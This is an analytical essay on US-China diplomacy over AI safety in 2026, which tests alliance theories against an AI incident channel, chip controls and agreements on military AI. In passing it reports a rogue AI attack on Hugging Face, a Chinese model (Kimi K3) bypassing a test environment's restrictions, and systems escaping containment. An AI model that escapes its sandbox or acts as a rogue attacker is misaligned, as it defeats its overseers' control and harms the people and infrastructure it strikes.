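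Chen's article is better evidence for Walt's theory than for Grieco's, although it makes cooperation look less likely. He worried about what American models could do to China, and that is a judgement about offensive capability and intentions. A government that ranks A as the greater threat will hesitate to rescue it even if it takes no pleasure in A's losses. Henry Gao, a law professor in Singapore, told the New York Times that Beijing was approaching AI safety talks with rivalry in mind and did not see safety as a shared humanitarian mission (reported in Spanish in Infobae's *El máximo jefe de espionaje de China advierte de los peligros*, 2026).

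The foreign ministry's best-known comment was about Amodei's essay, not the July attack. Amodei had written that a Chinese lead in AI would gravely endanger the world, but also that slowing AI down globally would require China's cooperation. When a reporter asked about the essay on 14 September, the ministry's spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI. The state-run newspaper Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

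A Chinese official could believe AI agents were dangerous and still dislike Amodei's terms. Los Angeles Times' *Beijing hits back at calls to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes the analyst Lizzi Lee, who asks what cooperation on safety would look like if the United States also restricted China's access to advanced computing power. Her question raises Grieco's original worry that an agreement can leave one side further behind even if both keep it. American leaders were also thinking about their relative position. The day before Guo spoke, President Trump played down calls to slow AI development and said that "whoever wins AI, wins".

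Eric Xu, rotating chairman of the Chinese technology company Huawei, wondered whether Chinese AI was advanced enough to face the risks that American companies were debating. He said Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" before they could "also feel the risks", according to a Reuters report quoted in The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*. A company that followed this suggestion would respond to a rival's accident by trying to catch up, much like the laggard in the one-sided version of Grieco's formula. Xu also acknowledged the need for balance, and nothing in his remark suggests that he welcomed the accident.

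Chinese companies already face some of these risks. NDTV reports that in August, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed the restrictions of a test environment belonging to Britain's AI Security Institute. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, warned in a recent paper that agents can behave in untrustworthy ways. According to ChinaTalk, Kyle Chan of Brookings expects China to do little of substance about AI safety until it regards the problem as its own. If he is right, an accident caused by a Chinese agent might do more to bring China into a common defence than another accident caused by an American agent.

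Beijing takes loss of control more seriously than the word "fearmongering" suggests, and it was preparing for such accidents before July. A Chinese safety framework from September 2024 considered that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and seek power. In May 2026, China's internet regulator and other agencies issued guidelines requiring developers of agents to get better at detecting and blocking improper behaviour. At a conference in Shanghai in July, President Xi said that AI should "always remain under human control".

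Officials may also have said different things in private than in public. A ministry that mocked American carelessness could have asked American experts for technical details the same week, or told its spies to look for them. Less than two weeks after Guo's remark, the two governments announced the incident channel. American researchers had already warned Chinese developers in a simpler way. OpenAI published its findings on 26 August, and METR and Redwood published theirs, all with Chinese translations, so Chinese developers could study the accident without asking either government.

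## What the United States and China have agreed, and what they withhold

Before 2026, the United States and China had held one official dialogue on AI, in May 2024. Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* likens it to "setting up the table" because it produced no substantive agreement. In 2026 the two presidents met three times and announced a channel for AI incidents. During the same months, the US government accused Chinese companies of copying American models and tightened its controls on chips. No rogue AI was crippling either country, so neither was in B's position, and their diplomacy shows only what rivals will give up to address a threat that has hardly hurt them yet.

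### From Beijing to Washington

When Trump visited Beijing in May, he and Xi agreed that their governments should hold a dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The attack on Hugging Face came two months later, so it cannot explain why the talks began, though it may have made them more urgent. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026) thought it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without such talks while incidents multiplied.

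On 20 September, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent met He Lifeng, the vice-premier who directs China's economic policy, in New York. Bessent told reporters that the United States had proposed a notification system for AI incidents that could threaten national security, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Bessent didn't explain how the system would work.

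Both men are mainly concerned with trade. According to 聯合新聞網's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese news report, they lead the AI dialogue, and their officials prepare it as part of the trade talks. This gives the dialogue two powerful sponsors but also exposes it to disputes over tariffs. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* reports that the two countries extended their trade truce by only two months beyond 10 November. If the truce collapsed in January, the AI dialogue could end too, even if both governments were as worried about AI as before.

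Xi visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. Before the talks, Trump wrote that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, while Xi spoke of keeping AI under human control (both quoted in Khaleej Times' *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents*, 2026). As the visit ended, Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) noted in *Before the first AI crisis* that the presidents had reached no formal AI agreement. Late that night, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a communication channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue". The two governments also agreed to speed up work on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

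### What the channel commits each side to

ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) prints both governments' statements. The White House wrote that the countries had agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents". "SI" is short for super intelligence, Trump's preferred name for all AI. China's State Council used the same words but wrote "AI" instead of "SI". Both governments promised another round of the dialogue, the Americans "by November" and the Chinese "in November".

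Each side has therefore committed to creating a channel, but neither sentence obliges it to send a warning, answer one, or act on the danger. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that nobody has said which incidents would be serious enough to warrant using it or what each side would tell the other. Two months later, the public statements still did not say who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

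Analysts have suggested quite different thresholds. Paul Triolo, a technology consultant who specialises in China, told VOA, the American government's international broadcaster, that a likely trigger was an AI agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expected the two sides to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. The attack on Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but probably not Chan's. Neither threshold would cover a system that had escaped from its test environment but not yet broken into anything, which is when a warning would be most useful. Melanie Sisson's broader categories include unexpected behaviour during AI research.

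Triolo also thinks that both governments would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents. Otherwise, officials could send only what a company chose to tell them, and the Australian case shows how long that can take. He would give the work to dedicated technical staff, perhaps in existing AI safety institutions. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, asks whether the two countries will use the channel effectively. According to The Straits Times, American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999 after American planes bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade.

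The lack of any duty to assist matters most for B's decision. Bessent has said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its own models. If a rogue AI escaped from one of A's companies and attacked A, A could use the channel to warn B, which would help B protect itself, and to explain that A had not ordered anything the rogue did on B's networks. B would still be free to decide whether to send engineers or shut down servers.

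A might not send the warning. Suppose there is a 10% chance that B mistakes the rogue's activity for an attack by A and retaliates, in which case A loses 50. A warning reduces this chance to 2%, so it is worth 4 to A. But B would also learn from it that A's defences are failing. If that makes B 10 percentage points more likely to exploit A's weakness, and A would lose 30 if B did, the expected loss is 3 and A still sends the warning. At 15 points, the expected loss is 4.5 and A stays silent. A's fear that B reasons in terms of relative gains could thus keep A silent even if B would have helped.

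The channel could still be useful. Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, examine earlier arrangements, such as the meetings in which American and Chinese military officers discuss safety at sea. They conclude that such talks can last if officials meet regularly, keep the subject narrow and gain something practical or strategic from taking part. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that if no agency can test models, set thresholds and authorise action, the leaders' endorsement will yield "a channel rather than a process".

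### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York that the two countries should have no illusions about their differences over AI, but he expected them to "exchange best practices for evaluating and testing advanced models before their release", according to ChinaTechNews' *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). This would be a bigger step than the channel if officials shared unpublished testing methods, which can help a competitor improve its own models, rather than a checklist that was already public.

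Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the meeting included this. China's foreign ministry said only that the countries should prevent AI security risks and keep AI under human control, without mentioning limits on military systems. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*, which compares the two accounts, adds that Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 to keep decisions about using nuclear weapons in human hands. The agreement Bessent described covers more than nuclear weapons, but so far only the US government has reported it. According to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, neither government has explained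 how anyone would monitor compliance.

Back in Washington on 20 November, Trump announced that he and Xi would "do some joint guardrails, the two of us". WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers little results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had insisted that regulation would help China win the AI race, and reports that he gave no details. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, he had rejected "any form of globalist regulation". The two positions are compatible, because two leaders can make their arrangement as loose as they like and either can drop it, while global rules would give other countries a say in what American companies do.

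WGCU also reports that Trump was under pressure over growing technology outages in the United States, which had led him to replace the White House's cyber director. If he blamed AI for the outages, balance-of-threat theory would explain his change of mind quite well. But WGCU does not say what caused them, and a president might also announce guardrails because voters were worried.

No public account has confirmed that officials met for the November round of the dialogue, which the Taiwanese report said was agreed for 27 November. When the White House announced the round in September, The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) took it to mean the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, so Washington could claim that it had kept its promise even if the officials did not meet. The next summit is the G20 in Miami on 14 and 15 December (WLRN's *The G20 summit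 is coming to Miami* (2026)). As of September, Trump and Xi both planned to attend.

### What each side kept back

Twelve days before the New York talks, three American agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese companies of "malicious campaigns" to copy American models. The companies, among them DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, had allegedly used distillation, which means training a model on a better model's answers. The agencies said this had probably happened with "Chinese government awareness". China called the accusation groundless.

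The US Commerce Department tightened its chip controls in the week of the Shenzhen meeting. 聯合新聞網's *美中爭奪AI霸權仍達共識 川習同意重大軍事決策須有人類把關*, which draws on Reuters, reports that the new measures cover chips in data centres outside China, where Chinese companies could otherwise rent computing power they are not allowed to buy. Trump said on 20 November that he wanted to sell China only "older chips" and could accept selling none.

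The chip controls look like relative-gains reasoning, because American companies lose sales so that Chinese ones fall behind. Suppose a sale is worth 10 to the United States and 30 to China. Under Grieco's formula, the United States values it at 10 − 20k and refuses if k is above 0.5. But an American official who did not care about rank could also refuse if he expected China to use the chips for cyberattacks. Bessent gave a similar reason when he said that American laboratories had to stay ahead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which people were reportedly using in such attacks. He sees a lead over China as protection against it, so we cannot tell from his statement which theory describes him better.

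The controls may also hurt China less than their prominence suggests. Bessent said Chinese companies had ordered few of the H200 chips they could buy under licence because they were trying to develop their own, though he thought they were many years behind. Trump conceded that China would make its own chips if the United States stopped selling them.

China has held things back too. In July, Quartz reported that Chinese authorities were discussing limits on foreign access to the country's most capable models, while the US government considered limiting American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Either measure could leave a company in Hugging Face's position with fewer tools to defend itself. The Straits Times reports that Beijing takes safety seriously but has objected to slowing AI development in ways that could stop it from catching up. That objection leaves open whether China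 would accept a slowdown that bound both countries equally, which the Trump administration has not offered.

Foreign Minister Wang Yi has shown more support for international rules than Trump has. On 23 October, he called for China and the United States to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). A month earlier, he said that fairness between the two countries meant rejecting a zero-sum game and not seeking "unilateral absolute advantage" (Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026)). Wang could have said these things out of concern for China's relative position, since a country that is slightly behind has every reason to want rules that restrain the leader. His statements therefore don't show that China cares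 less about relative gains than the United States does.

Not everything the two countries withhold from each other is evidence against an alliance. During the Second World War, the United States hid its atomic bomb project from the Soviet Union while sending it billions of dollars' worth of supplies. The two were allies against Germany and already wary of each other. A government could similarly deny its rival advanced chips in ordinary times and still send engineers if a rogue AI attacked that rival.

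### Whether the threat has begun to produce cooperation

Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University sees the notification system as a real step forward. He told The Straits Times that it "doesn't require both sides to first establish strategic mutual trust" because it rests on shared vulnerabilities. An analyst quoted in China Daily argues that cooperation on shared risks "is not a concession; it is responsible self-protection". George Chen of The Asia Group, an American consultancy, considered the New York talks a success because both sides had agreed to continue, and said substance would come only after trust.

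The order of events gives these analysts some support. The two governments agreed to talk in May, had a channel by September and reached a shared position on military AI in November. They kept going despite the copying accusations, which either side could easily have used as an excuse to stop. The talks also grew more specific as the year's AI incidents accumulated, which is what one would expect if officials were becoming more afraid.

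Other analysts doubt that the rivals will go much further. Harjani expects that "in terms of actually dialling back competition, little will change". Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks the September results may already be close to the limit of what the relationship allows, because the United States is ahead in AI but China is near enough to believe it can catch up. On this view, the governments have agreed only to measures, such as a telephone line, that leave both countries' AI capabilities unchanged.

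In line with this view, Kyle Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead "gives him more leeway" to approve the discussions, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. If so, the talks depend on the gap between the two countries as well as on the danger from AI, and Trump might lose interest if a Chinese company took the lead. Chan considers a grand bargain or an arms control treaty for AI very unlikely for the foreseeable future.

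The agreements themselves cannot show whether the hopeful or the sceptical view is right, because steps that require little sacrifice are likely in either case. Suppose, using invented figures, that an observer starts by thinking the two views equally probable, and that the chance of an incident channel is 90% if the hopeful view is right and 80% if the sceptical one is. Creating the channel would raise the probability of the hopeful view only to 53%. A step that required a large sacrifice would be more informative. If its chances were 40% on the hopeful view and 5% on the sceptical one, taking it would raise the probability of the hopeful view from 50% to 89%. Nothing either government has announced so far seems to require such a sacrifice.

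The sceptics' case therefore describes 2026 better than it predicts how rivals would act in an emergency, when the danger would be far greater.

### Acts that would settle the question

An alert sent through the channel would be a start, though some alerts would prove more than others. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Christopher LaRoche asks how either government would assure the other that it had not ordered an attack if AI agents got into sensitive infrastructure. A government in that position would want to send an alert simply to avoid retaliation. A government would give up more by reporting an escaped system that had so far harmed only its own companies, especially if it did so before the press found out and gave the other side enough technical detail to search its own networks.

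The other government's next actions would be better evidence still. If it shut down the rogue AI's servers on its own soil, it might only be protecting itself, but relative-gains theory would have trouble explaining why it lent specialists to restore the victim's hospitals or electricity supply. A refusal to help would be harder to interpret, since the government might be protecting its spies' methods. Stealing secrets or moving ships towards a disputed island while the victim was distracted would be much clearer evidence for relative-gains theory.

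The two governments could also reveal their intentions before any emergency by publishing a reporting threshold, requiring their companies to report everything above it, and letting each other's technical staff take part in an exercise. Companies would dislike the reporting rule, and an exercise would show each side how well the other's defenders worked. A promise not to exploit an AI emergency would be easy to make, but breaking it would at least be embarrassing.

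A change in the chip rules would be a poor test, even though it would attract the most attention. Trump's officials disagree about whether to sell chips to China for commercial reasons, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick has favoured it. If sales went up, an outsider could not easily tell whether the government feared AI more, feared China less or wanted the money.

Governments would probably keep alerts secret, so outsiders might not see the best evidence for years. They could still look for traces, such as Chinese companies fixing a software flaw several days before its American discoverers made it public. That would probably mean somebody had warned the companies.
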